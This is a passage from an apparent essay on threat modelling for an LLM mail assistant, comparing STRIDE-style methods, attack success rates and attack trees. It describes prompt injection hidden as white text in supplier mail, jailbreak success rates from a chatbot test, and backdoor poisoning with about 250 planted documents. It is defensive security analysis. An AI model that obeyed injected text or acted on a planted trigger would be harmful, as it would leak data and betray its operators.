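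The analysis dropped the case files because they were not directly critical to the company. But they are the text in this system that comes from outside, so they could carry an injected instruction. Ranking assets by their value to the company makes injections harder to find, because a stranger's message usually has little value to the company. The method works better for poisoned training data. Von der Assen and colleagues tell users to draw the collection of training data even if another company trained the model, and an untrusted source of that data then indicates a risk of poisoning.

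### Separate entries for the language model

*ASTRIDE* takes the simpler approach of adding a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. This category covers prompt injection, poisoning of an agent's context or memory, subverted reasoning and unsafe tool use. Three fine-tuned models separately examine an image of the diagram, and each lists threats with the affected component and a mitigation. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, combines their lists into one.

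The white text belongs under A, but it is also still elevation of privilege and ends in information disclosure, because A overlaps with the older categories. Each of STRIDE's letters corresponds to a property that a defence has to restore, but A has no property of its own. It groups known attacks on a kind of component, so an analyst cannot use its definition to work out what an unknown attack would look like. The invented fact does not fit under A either, because it did not result from an attack.

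*ASTRIDE* claims accurate threat models, but its evidence consists of training curves and a few before-and-after examples. Before fine-tuning, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterwards, it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use. The fine-tuning data, about 1,200 automatically generated records, was labelled with these same threats, so the model may simply have learned the list. The paper gives no accuracy figures and notes signs of overfitting, meaning the model did better on its training examples than on new ones.

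*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) keeps STRIDE unchanged and adds a second list of threats. The team draws an ordinary data-flow diagram, which Shostack thinks needs no extension for language models, and applies STRIDE to the entire system. It then considers eight further threats for each language model or chatbot. The questions below adapt these threats to the mail assistant.

| Threat | Question for the mail assistant |
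|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Could a supplier's message make the assistant send a document? |
| Hallucination | What happens if a reply contains an invented fact? |
| Anthropomorphisation | Are we relying on the assistant to sense that a request is odd? |
| Non-explainable answers | Could we explain to a customer why the assistant refused him? |
| Training issues | What might the model have learned from bad data, whether planted or accidental? |
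| Over-reliance | Which replies go out without anyone reading them? |
| Missing security engineering | Did we do the usual security work on everything else? |
| Biases | Does the assistant treat some groups of customers worse than others? |

This passes the test for keeping the method's structure. A system without a language model gets no extra threats, and the mail assistant gets eight, for a total of 69. Shostack says in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that going through them takes less than an hour.

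The white text and the invented fact each match an entry by name. The price list falls under over-reliance, because nobody checked the recipients. It might also fall under anthropomorphisation, because the employee expected the software to know, as a human assistant would have, that "everyone" did not include competitors.

Shostack cites research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. His advice is for companies that call a model. They cannot change its training data, but they can consider it when choosing a model. He leaves out threats to those who train their own models, so his eight threats do not cover poisoning of the folder of old mail. The team would have to find that attack with STRIDE, as tampering with a data store.

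Shostack says he developed and validated the list with large cloud companies and banks, but he has published no results. He advises anyone in doubt to try it.

### Seven layers instead of elements

MAESTRO changes how analysts divide up the system. Huang assigns its parts to seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks, the software for building agents
4. deployment and infrastructure
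5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other agents

The analyst looks up the threats for each layer, 50 in all, and then considers five kinds of threat that cross layers. The remaining steps are to rate the risks, plan mitigations and monitor the system.

Huang's main argument for layers is that attacks move between them. In his example, an attacker exploits a flaw in the infrastructure to reach a running agent, then uses that access to put malicious data into the agent's store, which poisons the model's next update. An analyst who looked up each element separately could record three threats without seeing that they form one attack. Layers can also draw attention to parts missing from the diagram. The mail assistant's diagram omits monitoring, so STRIDE per element raises no threats to it, but an analyst who reaches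 layer 5 has to ask how the company would notice the assistant misbehaving.

Sorting threats by layer is less clear-cut than the diagram of layers makes it look. Huang lists data poisoning under both foundation models and data operations. He names prompt injection only in a separate discussion of design patterns, where an attacker writes prompts to get past a chatbot's safety filters. An analyst could file the supplier's white text under adversarial examples in layer 1, malicious data in retrieved documents in layer 2, weak input validation in layer 3 or misuse of tools in layer 7. Even overload is ambiguous, since Bishop Fox puts a shortage of computing power in layer 1 and Huang puts overloaded infrastructure in layer 4.

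The two cases without an attacker fit worse. Huang has no entry for invented facts. He criticises older frameworks for ignoring goals that diverge from the intended purpose, but his layer 7 entry covers attackers who manipulate an agent's goals, and the employee who asked for the price list to go out was not an attacker. A later document, MAESTRO's *Agentic Risk Factors*, treats non-determinism and autonomy as properties that worsen threats at every layer, not as threats themselves. On that view, the 60-day policy would worsen some other threat, but no other threat is present.

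Shostack briefly criticises MAESTRO in a table comparing his own list with six alternatives. He rates it "very high" in effort to learn and high in effort to use, leaves its other columns unevaluated, and explains only that it does not follow the four questions. He is also judging a competitor to his own list, which he rates as low-effort. His objection about the four questions is somewhat weaker now, because the current MAESTRO process has analysts document data flows and trust boundaries before they identify threats. These steps roughly correspond to "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?"

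His point about effort is stronger. The MAESTRO guidance for systems with a single agent keeps all seven layers, with some adjustments. A team with one mail assistant would still have to consider entries such as fake ratings in a marketplace for agents, if only to dismiss them. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call the framework an excellent conceptual map. They also observe that companies already run agents in production without matching threat models, and they do not attribute this to a lack of knowledge. If teams know what to do and still don't do it, the amount of work involved matters a great deal.

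### Finding a threat is harder than classifying it

| Method | White text | Poisoned old mail | Invented policy | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Elevation of privilege | Tampering | No clear place | Information disclosure |
| STRIDE-AI | Elevation of privilege, as is any outsider's message | Tampering | Denial of service, at a stretch | No place under the new definition |
| ThreatFinderAI | Depends on the catalogue | Data poisoning | Depends on the catalogue | Sensitive data in the output |
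| *ASTRIDE* | Attack on an agent | Tampering | No clear place | Information disclosure |
| PHANTOM-B with STRIDE | Prompt injection | Tampering | Hallucination | Over-reliance |
| MAESTRO | Any of several layers | Layers 1 and 2 | No entry | No clear entry |

STRIDE has a category for about as many of the cases as most of its successors do. But the table was easy to fill in because the cases were already known. An analyst with a new design doesn't know the cases yet, and needs a list that helps find them.

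The white text fits into STRIDE, but STRIDE gives an analyst little help in finding it. PHANTOM-B makes it easy to find because prompt injection is the first entry. The obvious reason is that prompt injection was well known in the field by 2026. Mauri and Damiani's 2021 catalogue doesn't include it. Huang mentioned it in passing in February 2025, *ASTRIDE* built a category around it that December, and Shostack put it first in his list in July 2026. These methods were for different systems, so the sequence is only rough evidence, but it suggests that threats were added to the lists after the attacks became known.

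Two of the procedures could have found a problem before it had a name, because the analyst asks about a part of the design and does not need to recognise an attack. Propagating integrity labels reveals that a stranger's text can trigger a reply, whatever the text says. Mauri and Damiani's question about how an asset can fail leads the analyst to consider false items and altered labels, even if the analyst has never heard of poisoning. The same question would have led the analyst to the invented returns policy if Mauri and Damiani's entry for a model's results had included plausible falsehoods.

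### Threats without an attacker

Whether the invented policy belongs in a threat model is also debatable. A mistake in an ordinary reply template could promise customers the same 60 days, and most companies would call that a bug rather than a security threat.

Under Kohnfelder and Garg's definition, a threat can be an accident, so it does not need an attacker. The price list clearly qualifies, because confidential information reached a competitor, and a confidentiality label that excluded the competitor would have stopped it. The returns policy is a harder case, because it may cost the company money but the system loses none of the six security properties.

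A reasonable rule is to count an accident as a security threat if it destroys a property that the team would also protect against an attacker. This rule covers the price list, but it covers the returns policy only if customers can exploit the weakness. A customer who notices that leading questions produce generous answers can ask them on purpose and use the invented fact to obtain a promise they had no right to.

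Shostack's list covers more. It includes biases partly because a biased model can lead a company to break the law, for instance in hiring. This fits his wish to keep "What can go wrong?" broad, but it makes some findings harder to act on. A security team can limit what the assistant is allowed to send, but it may have neither the authority nor the knowledge to decide how the company should treat its customers, so someone has to pass such findings to people who can act on them.

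### Prompts, categories and growing lists

Shostack has an answer to complaints that his eight threats overlap. He intends them as "prompts, rather than categories", reminders that help a team get from a general threat to a specific one. He doesn't consider it a defect if a team has trouble deciding which heading a specific threat belongs under, such as whether the price list is over-reliance or anthropomorphisation, as long as somebody thought of the threat.

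This is a good defence for the step of finding threats, because overlap wastes a little time while a gap can leave a threat undiscovered. He also says that general vulnerability lists cover what goes wrong with language models generally, while his covers what can go wrong in a particular system. But his eight headings are as general as any other list. They become specific when a team applies each one to a component in its own diagram, and a team could do the same with OWASP's list.

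Categories are still useful after the team has found a threat, because they can suggest defences. Calling the white text "prompt injection" suggests trying to recognise injected sentences, whereas calling it elevation of privilege suggests reducing what the assistant may do, which works even when those sentences go unrecognised. Shostack reasons similarly when he describes prompt injection as a demonstration that controls have failed, with consequences limited only by what the model can do. He leaves defences out of PHANTOM-B because they change faster than the threats, so a team needs STRIDE or something like it to choose them.

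A more serious objection concerns lists that grow with every new attack. If the team found prompt injection because someone had added it to the list, they learned of the threat from news of earlier attacks and used the diagram only to locate it. Such a list can't include an attack until it is already known. It also gets longer until only specialists can use it, so the old problem of relying on experience returns in another form.

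STRIDE also came from experience, and its threat trees also grow with new attacks, but those additions go below the six categories and don't change them. The categories can stay the same because a new attack usually violates a property that one of them already covers. For example, prompt injection was a new attack, but what the supplier gained by it falls under a category that dates from 1999.

Shostack seeks similar stability by naming kinds of threat rather than individual attacks. He compares the kinds to genres of music and the attacks to new songs, which keep appearing. This may work for over-reliance, which doesn't depend on any particular technique. It is less convincing for prompt injection, which is a technique, and for missing security engineering, which he calls a catch-all. He also acknowledges that the list reflects how companies designed and deployed language models in 2026.

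### Six categories and a question about wrong output

The third commitment, to a fixed list of threat categories, holds for security threats. None of the five methods shows that a learned component can lose a security property outside STRIDE's six. STRIDE lacked a way to get from a category to an attack, and integrity labels and questions about how training data can fail supply much of it. Catalogues and PHANTOM-B can supply more, as long as the team treats them as replaceable lists below the categories, like the branches of a threat tree.

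The six categories do not cover harm from wrong output that violates no security property. A team can cover such harm by adding one fixed question for each action that a learned component's output can trigger: what happens if the output is wrong, or follows the request too literally, even though nobody attacked the system? The note on the language model already lists those actions. The mail assistant has two, saving a note and sending a reply, so the team has two questions to answer in addition to the 61 candidate threats. A system without learned components needs no extra questions.

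## Findings that hold only with some probability

The fourth commitment is that a threat is either open or closed. In the spoofing example, one test with a forged message was enough to close the bug, because the mail server's signature check treats every forged message alike. Suppose the team defends the language model with a system prompt telling it to ignore instructions in mail, and the model still follows 15% of them. A single test attack has an 85% chance of failing, and three in a row have a 61% chance of all failing. If the team again tests with only one message, it will probably close a threat that still exists.

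A small remaining risk doesn't by itself break the commitment, because Hernan and colleagues treated closing a threat as a decision, not a proof. But the team has to know roughly how large the risk is, and a pass/fail test can't measure that.

### Error rate, attack success rate and attack frequency

A percentage in a report on a language model can refer to any of three probabilities, and a company has to estimate each one differently.

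| Probability | Example for the mail assistant | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate: the model errs on ordinary input | A summary gives the wrong delivery date although nobody attacked | Check a random sample of real answers |
| Attack success rate: a given attack works | White text makes the assistant send the contract | Run the attack many times under stated conditions |
| Attack frequency: someone attacks | A supplier decides to put white text in a message | Past incidents and judgement |

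The error rate is the easiest to measure, because ordinary mail arrives every day. Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* cites a leaderboard on which the best models make something up in just under 1% of short summaries. Whether 1% is low depends on the task. Kucharski imagines agents that scan reports for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up on a given day, and that are wrong 1% of the time. Over 100,000 days, they would report about 99 of 100 real events and raise about 999 false alarms, so about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. A classifier that looks for injected instructions in mail has the same problem, since nearly all mail is harmless.

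The attack success rate is the probability that an attack succeeds, given that someone attempts it. A company can measure this rate, but the result applies only to the attacks, model and system prompt used in the test.

Testing the assistant can't show how often it will be attacked, because that depends on people outside the company. Suppose the assistant reads 1,000 messages from outsiders a day and 10% of injections succeed. If one message in 10,000 contains an injection, the company can expect three or four successful attacks a year. If one in 1,000 does, it can expect about 36 a year, and if one in 100,000 does, about one every three years. So a team that has measured the success rate accurately can still misjudge the number of incidents by a factor of a hundred. The attack frequency may also rise with the success rate, since attackers have reason to prefer targets where their attacks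 work.

### Fifty prompts against a chatbot

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) measured an attack success rate as part of a STRIDE analysis. The method shares only its name with Mauri and Damiani's. It keeps the six STRIDE letters and gives each a meaning for AI systems. Elevation of privilege, for example, becomes getting around a model's safety training. Analysts also mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the data flows but don't attach numbers to them.

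The test system was a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta. It answered questions about a fictional company's products and took customers' e-mails into its context, so it closely resembles the mail assistant. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz wrote or collected 50 adversarial prompts, ten of each of five kinds, and ran each one three times to allow for chance. They counted a run as a success if the chatbot left its intended scope, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the answers independently and settled disagreements by consensus.

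They then added two defences. The software stripped markup from retrieved documents, and it put delimiters around the text of e-mails, much as Microsoft's Spotlighting does. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Kind of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70 | 10 |
| Payload splitting (an instruction spread over several fragments) | 90 | 20 |
| Context manipulation | 80 | 15 |
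| Role-play escalation | 85 | 20 |
| Indirect injection through retrieved documents | 75 | 10 |
| Overall | 80 | 15 |

The percentages cannot all be exact, because each kind of attack had 30 runs and 85% of 30 is 25.5. They are presumably rounded, which makes little difference to a drop from 80% to 15%.

A bigger concern is that some of the successes counted in the rates might not be vulnerabilities by Microsoft's standard, which requires a security impact. In the published example, an e-mail containing a fake system message led the chatbot to announce that it had made a customer an administrator and to print a list of users with their passwords. The description of the test includes no tool for changing privileges and no user database, so the chatbot may have invented both the privilege change and the list.

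Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz turn their findings into a risk score by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Before the defences, they gave indirect injection a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, for a score of 20, or critical. Afterwards they lowered the likelihood to 2, for a score of 10, or medium. However, their likelihood scale describes what an attacker needs, from great resources at 1 to freely available automated tools at 5. Delimiters do not make such tools harder to obtain, and the scale has no rule for converting a success rate of 15% into a 2. Another analyst might have chosen 3, for a score of 15, or high. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement and plan a study with several assessors.

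### An attacker with more than one try

A success rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attack that works 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Against the defended chatbot, where each attempt works 15% of the time, the attacker would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Against the undefended chatbot, a single attempt works 80% of the time, so the defences would make the attacker send nine more messages for the same chance of success.

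The attempts in the test were not independent. Three runs of the same prompt share their wording, and ten prompts of the same kind share an idea. After the defences, three of the 30 indirect injection runs (10%) succeeded. Three prompts may have worked once each, or one prompt may have worked all three times. In the second case, repeating a failed prompt gains the attacker nothing, but anyone who finds the one good prompt succeeds whenever they use it. The published average is the same in both cases, so a team should ask for results per prompt.

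Repeated runs also make the average itself less certain. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, the 150 runs carry about as much information as

150 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation that is 150, and if a prompt always gives the same result it is 50. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give no margin of error. For 150 independent runs, a standard 95% confidence interval around 15% would extend from about 10% to 22%, and for 50 it would extend from about 8% to 27%. Even the wider interval is far below 80%, so the defences clearly helped against these prompts. They had less effect on whether the team can close the threat, because neither interval comes near zero.

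An attack that sometimes works can still fail every time in a test. If it works 2% of the time, 150 independent attempts will all fail in about one test in 20, so a test with no successes is still consistent with a success rate of about 2%. With only 50 independent attempts, it is consistent with a rate of about 6%. An attacker who sends 100 messages, each with an independent 2% chance of success, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

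The team can also work backwards from the risk the company accepts. If the company accepts a 5% chance that a persistent stranger succeeds within 100 messages, the success rate per message has to be below about 0.05%. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would need some 5,800 independent attacks without a single success. Automated tests can run that many, but it is hard to think of 5,800 attacks that differ enough to count as independent.

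All these figures are averages over a fixed set of attacks that the testers chose. They do not put an upper limit on how often an adaptive attacker will succeed, because such an attacker learns from each failure and looks for the attack that works best.

### Combining the steps of an attack

Most attacks need several steps, which analysts can arrange in an attack tree. As in Shostack's threat trees, the attacker needs only one of the branches that meet in an "or", but all of those that meet in an "and".

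Suppose the supplier's message gets past the mail filter with probability 0.9 and past a classifier for injected instructions with probability 0.8, and the model follows the white text with probability 0.5. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

But all three steps depend on the wording of one message. A request that sounds like ordinary business may get past the filter and the classifier and also persuade the model. If every message that persuades the model also gets past the other two, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5, which is the maximum because the attack can't succeed more often than its hardest step. The probability could be as low as 0.2 if the filter and the classifier catch only messages that would have persuaded the model.

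Multiplying probabilities is therefore risky when the steps have a common cause. John D. Cook writes on his blog that when he hears of a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure, he reads it as one in a million at best, because people so often wrongly assume independence. His example is Sally Clark, a British mother who lost two children to cot death. The courts squared the probability of one such death to get the probability of two, although siblings share genes and a home.

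Components of an AI system can also fail from a shared cause. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) points out that when an AI component fails, the likelihood of failure in connected components can change. Litvak's phishing mail got past nine of eleven models, which suggests that models also share weaknesses. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of injections would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they always missed the same ones. A team that buys a second classifier built on the same model may therefore gain very little protection.

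An "or" has the opposite problem, because considering only the easiest route can underestimate the attacker's chance of success. If two routes each succeed with probability 0.3, this method gives 0.3. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.51 if the routes are independent, and can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 depending on how they are correlated.

### Scores in two healthcare studies

The two 2026 studies of a healthcare assistant by Neha Nagaraja and Hayretdin Bahsi, mentioned earlier, use attack trees to arrange the threats from a STRIDE analysis under three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to the records. The trees show how a threat to one element can make a threat to another possible, which the STRIDE table does not.

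In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, the likelihoods are ratings from 1 to 5. Nagaraja and Bahsi assigned them by judging how much an attacker must know about clinical routines and how much technical effort the attack takes. For each risk, they rated the likelihood of the easiest path and multiplied it by the impact. A manipulated diagnosis of a critical illness scores 4 × 5 = 20, because typing a malicious prompt takes little skill and the patient could die. Mixing up the contexts of two patients scores 3 × 3 = 9.

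These ratings are ranks, so a 4 does not mean twice as likely as a 2, and it is unclear how to combine them along a path. An attacker who wants an unapproved procedure carried out needs prompt injection, rated 4, and usually some control over the program that assigns tasks, rated 2 to 3. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose 3 for the combination, as a balance between the two ratings. They have not yet checked their ratings with clinicians and security practitioners.

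*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* replaces the ratings with scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws. Its exploitability score is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

where the four factors stand for how close the attacker must get (attack vector), how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. For each step in a tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a publicly listed flaw that resembles it and borrowed that flaw's score. Where they found no good match, they adapted the score of a similar flaw. The scores thus come from public records, which is an improvement on private judgement, but nobody attacked the healthcare assistant to obtain them.

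In the case of prompt injection, an attacker first has to control what reaches the model. The tree lists five ways to do this, with scores from 2.07 for a stolen access key to 3.89 for a hijacked computer. The attacker needs only one of them, so this step gets the highest score, 3.89. The next step, injecting the prompt, also scores 3.89. The attacker needs both steps, so the path gets the lower of their scores, which is again 3.89. Adding 3.60 for impact and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10, which is rated high.

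The rules for combining exploitability scores correspond to limits on probabilities, although the scores themselves are not probabilities. Taking the lowest score in an "and" is like assuming that the steps fully share a cause, as in the case above where three steps gave 0.5, and is suitably cautious. Taking the highest score in an "or" is like counting only the easiest route, so an attacker with five ways in gets the same score as an attacker with only the easiest.

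The rules also affect which defences look worthwhile. Nagaraja and Bahsi compared four packages of defences against prompt injection, with cost levels from 1 to 4:

| Defences | Path exploitability | Final score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Secure the users' computers | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Secure all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Filter and mark the prompts | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
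| Secure all five ways in, with human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Under this scoring, human approval adds nothing once the five entry points are secure, because the lowest score already determines the result. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this useful because it keeps a hospital from paying twice, though they still see a place for approval as a safeguard. But a doctor who has to approve a procedure may well stop an attack that got through every other defence. If the scores were probabilities, an additional defence would lower the attack's chance of success unless it failed whenever the others did.

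More seriously, the tree requires one of the five ways in for every prompt injection, including indirect injection through a knowledge base. Someone who can plant text in the knowledge base doesn't need to hijack a user's computer. The supplier in the mail example needs none of the five, since anyone may send the company mail. Securing all five would lower the calculated score from 7.5 to 5.3 without making the white text any less likely to work.

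The scores hardly distinguish between threats before defences are in place. Thirteen of the 15 main branches score 7.5, so a hospital would need another way to decide which of them to deal with first. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the attacks are all serious and easy to launch over a network, and that the scores are more useful for comparing defences. They also acknowledge that this version of CVSS cannot represent some features of language models, such as agents that call tools in endless loops.

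### Microsoft's argument against multiplying

Microsoft rejects the usual practice of multiplying impact by likelihood for systems used on a massive scale. It writes that an event that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day when a product is in use worldwide. At five billion interactions a day, it would happen 5,000 times. Multiplying a severe impact by a tiny likelihood gives a low score, so teams feel pressure to dismiss the risk. Microsoft instead sets priority by impact alone and uses likelihood to choose the response. Frequent failures need automatic controls, but people can review rare, severe ones individually.

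This argument is persuasive against scales from 1 to 5. On the scale in the first healthcare study, a catastrophic but rare risk scores 5 × 1 = 5, while a moderate but likely one scores 3 × 4 = 12. The catastrophic risk could still kill someone every week if enough hospitals used the product.

Multiplying likelihood by harm still works if the calculation uses the number of cases rather than the likelihood per interaction. Five billion uses a day with a one-in-a-million chance of failure produce 5,000 cases a day, and multiplying those by the harm per case gives a very large number. A single company whose employees use the mail assistant 200 times a day would see the same failure about once in 14 years. The vendor that sells the assistant to thousands of companies has good reason to worry about it, but for any one customer it may deserve less attention than a threat that occurs every month.

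The other difficulty is that defenders have limited resources and must know where to focus them, as Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM in the Middle*, a review based on 198 works about attacks and defences. Ranking failures by impact alone leaves many ties, because a language model with powerful tools can cause severe harm in many ways. The obvious ways to break these ties are by how often each failure would occur and how much it would cost to prevent.

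In its severity classification for AI vulnerabilities, Microsoft rates a prompt injection that steals another user's data as critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and as important, one level lower, if the victim has to click. The harm is the same in both cases, but the attack succeeds more easily when no click is needed, and ease of success is part of likelihood.

A team can keep the sound part of Microsoft's argument by sorting threats first by impact, then by expected number of cases within each impact level. A severe threat then cannot be left off the list because someone guessed a low likelihood. The team should give the expected number as a range, because little is known about attack frequency. Microsoft also advises teams to decide early which actions a system must never take. The team doesn't need to estimate likelihood for those actions if ordinary code prevents them.

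### Earlier work on uncertainty in diagrams

Researchers had added probability and uncertainty to design models before language models became common components. In *Quantifying Risks to Data Assets*, Vasilevskaya and Nadjm-Tehrani define two probabilistic measures of risk, one for data confidentiality and one for data integrity. They calculate both from models of the system's functions, its hardware platform and possible attacks, and demonstrate them on an electricity meter in a smart grid. They recommend modelling the attacker's behaviour separately from the system's design. For the mail assistant, this would let the team revise its guess about how often suppliers attack without redrawing the design.

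*xDECAF* (Arp, Hüller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from a group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that works directly with data-flow diagrams. The tool attaches labels to elements and data, passes the labels along the flows and checks rules about them. A rule for the mail assistant might be that data labelled "untrusted" never flows to an element labelled "sends mail". The tool can handle large systems, as its collection of examples includes diagrams with up to 923 elements and the most complex take no more than a minute to analyse.

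Arp and colleagues summarise two ways in which Sebastian Hahner and colleagues extended this analysis to designs that are partly undecided or unknown. One passes uncertainty along the flows, like a label, to predict which parts of the system it could affect. The other creates variants of each uncertain flow and checks the rules for every variant. For instance, a company that hasn't decided whether to run the language model itself or call a vendor's could check both designs and find that only the vendor's version sends customer data abroad. *An Extensible Framework for Architecture-Based Data Flow Analysis for Information Security* (Boltz, Hahner and colleagues, 2024) lists related extensions, including one that traces a violation back to the uncertainty that caused it.

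These extensions largely keep the fourth commitment, because the labels have discrete values and a rule either holds or fails within each variant. An analyst could represent the white text with two variants, one in which the model ignores it and one in which the model follows it. The analysis would find a violation in the second variant, but it would not show whether the model follows the text once in ten messages or once in a million. Another tool from the same institute ranks uncertain points by how often they contribute to violations, but it counts every variant equally, however rarely that variant occurs in practice.

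The team can decide whether a threat exists by checking whether a violation is possible, so it doesn't have to invent probabilities. It needs a rate only when it has to decide whether a defence is good enough.

### Closing a threat with a rate attached

The fourth commitment holds where ordinary code enforces the defence, as with the label checks that stop an untrusted message from triggering a reply. The team can test and read this code, then close the threat in the same limited sense as the forged-mail threat. Where the defence depends on how the model responds to a text, the commitment fails as Microsoft's engineers first used it, because no practical number of failed attacks can show that the next one will fail.

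The team can still accept the remaining risk and record what it accepted: the attack success rate with its margin of error, the number of different attacks used to measure it, the model and system prompt tested, and the worst that a successful attack could do. The worst case is the most dependable of these, since it follows from the assistant's permissions and doesn't change when an attacker finds better wording. The success rate goes out of date sooner, for example when the vendor updates the model.

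This record does not change the list of candidate threats, which still comes entirely from the diagram, and threats to ordinary components need no rate. The change therefore passes the test for keeping the method's structure. But for a threat to the model, "closed" now means that somebody has accepted a risk of a certain size for the time being. A team that sees only that word in its bug tracker could easily assume the threat has been eliminated.

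## Diagrams drawn once, for systems that keep changing

The fifth commitment is that a diagram stays true until someone changes the design. On this condition, Osterman at Microsoft called threats permanent.

A diagram of the mail assistant can go out of date in two ways. First, the model's behaviour may change while all 18 elements stay as drawn, for example because the vendor has replaced the model. The list of 61 candidate threats is then still complete, but some of the team's decisions about them may be wrong. Second, the assistant may combine its tools in a new way and move data along a path that nobody drew, which leaves gaps in the list.

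An update to ordinary software, such as a mail server, can introduce a flaw without changing the data-flow diagram, but somebody at the company usually installs that update and knows its version number. A language model's behaviour can change through its training data, its provider or its memory without anyone on the team deciding to change it.

### Training data in the diagram

Microsoft included training data in threat modelling as early as November 2019. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told teams to change how they view trust boundaries and to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and whoever supplies it. In one example, a company trains a model on oil prices from a well-known website. Someone who breaks into that website can poison the model without touching the company's systems. The guidance includes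 a long list of review questions, such as whether the team trains on input from users.

Shostack replied two months later, in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). He was puzzled by the advice to change how one views trust boundaries, because it seemed to mean only that teams should keep track of all of them. He thought much of the guidance refined steps teams already took. For instance, the question about user input amounts to asking whether the team has drawn a data-flow diagram that includes the training data.

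Shostack also showed how a drawing can correct a mistake in a threat description. A related Microsoft document stated that an attacker needs no special privileges to add noise to an X-ray image so that a model misreads it. He sketched such a system and pointed out that the attacker would need privileges to write the altered image back to the clinic's image store.

His suggestion works well for the mail assistant if the company trains the model further on old mail. The team adds a folder of old mail, a training program and a store for the weights. Four new flows run from the mail server to the folder, then to the training program, the weights and the language model. This raises the number of candidate threats from 61 to 85. Anyone can now also answer Microsoft's question about input from users by following the arrows from the outside sender to the weights.

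A worked example also supports him. *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, analyses Husky AI, a program that recognises photographs of huskies. The blogger trained the model himself on images from a Bing search, so the diagram could include the whole process. Microsoft's threat modelling tool listed 96 threats, and he used STRIDE to sort the ones that mattered. They included tampering with the stored training images or the finished model file, and denying having changed that file.

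He marked one threat, that an attacker could upload many images with wrong labels, as not applicable because Husky AI does not learn from what its users upload. The diagram supports this conclusion, since it has no flow from the uploads to the training data. But if somebody later decides to improve the model with users' photographs, the threat becomes real, and the team will notice only if it returns to the diagram.

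In Microsoft's guidance, Marshall and colleagues also ask how a team would know that someone had poisoned its data, how it would notice wrong output that raises no error, and whether it could go back to an earlier model. The diagram shows where poisoned data would enter, but not whether the team would notice or could recover. Its four flows also stay the same from one monthly training run to the next, even though each run produces a different model and last month's attack tests no longer apply.

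On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack says he would not expect a STRIDE analysis to find attacks like the altered X-ray unless the analysts had special training. He also rewords several of Microsoft's questions so that a team can ask them during design. He adds a question about how the team will bring in each new data source, which implies that the diagram will change.

### Training data that belongs to a provider

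A company that calls a provider's model can also include the provider's training data in its diagram, as an external entity with a flow into the model. The table will then list tampering with that flow. But nobody at the company can inspect the data, check where it came from or find out when the provider adds more. The diagram helps the team find the threat, but the team can do little about it except choose its provider carefully and limit what the model can do.

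The threat from data poisoning depends partly on how much data an attacker has to plant. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in the largest experiment of its kind at the time.

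They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The goal was to create a backdoor, meaning that the model would behave normally until it read the trigger and then write gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the models with 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of poisoned examples largely determined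 whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors. A backdoor that makes an agent send out documents under certain conditions might need many more examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

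These results make the threat more plausible for a company that rents its model, but they do not give the company a new way to check for a backdoor. Ordinary tests will probably not set the backdoor off, because the company does not know the trigger. If a company trains on its own mail, a supplier could send it 250 messages in a year, at one per working day. The comparison is imperfect, because Souly and colleagues wrote both the request and the answer in each poisoned fine-tuning example, whereas the supplier writes only the message and an employee writes the reply.

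### Updates that nobody announces

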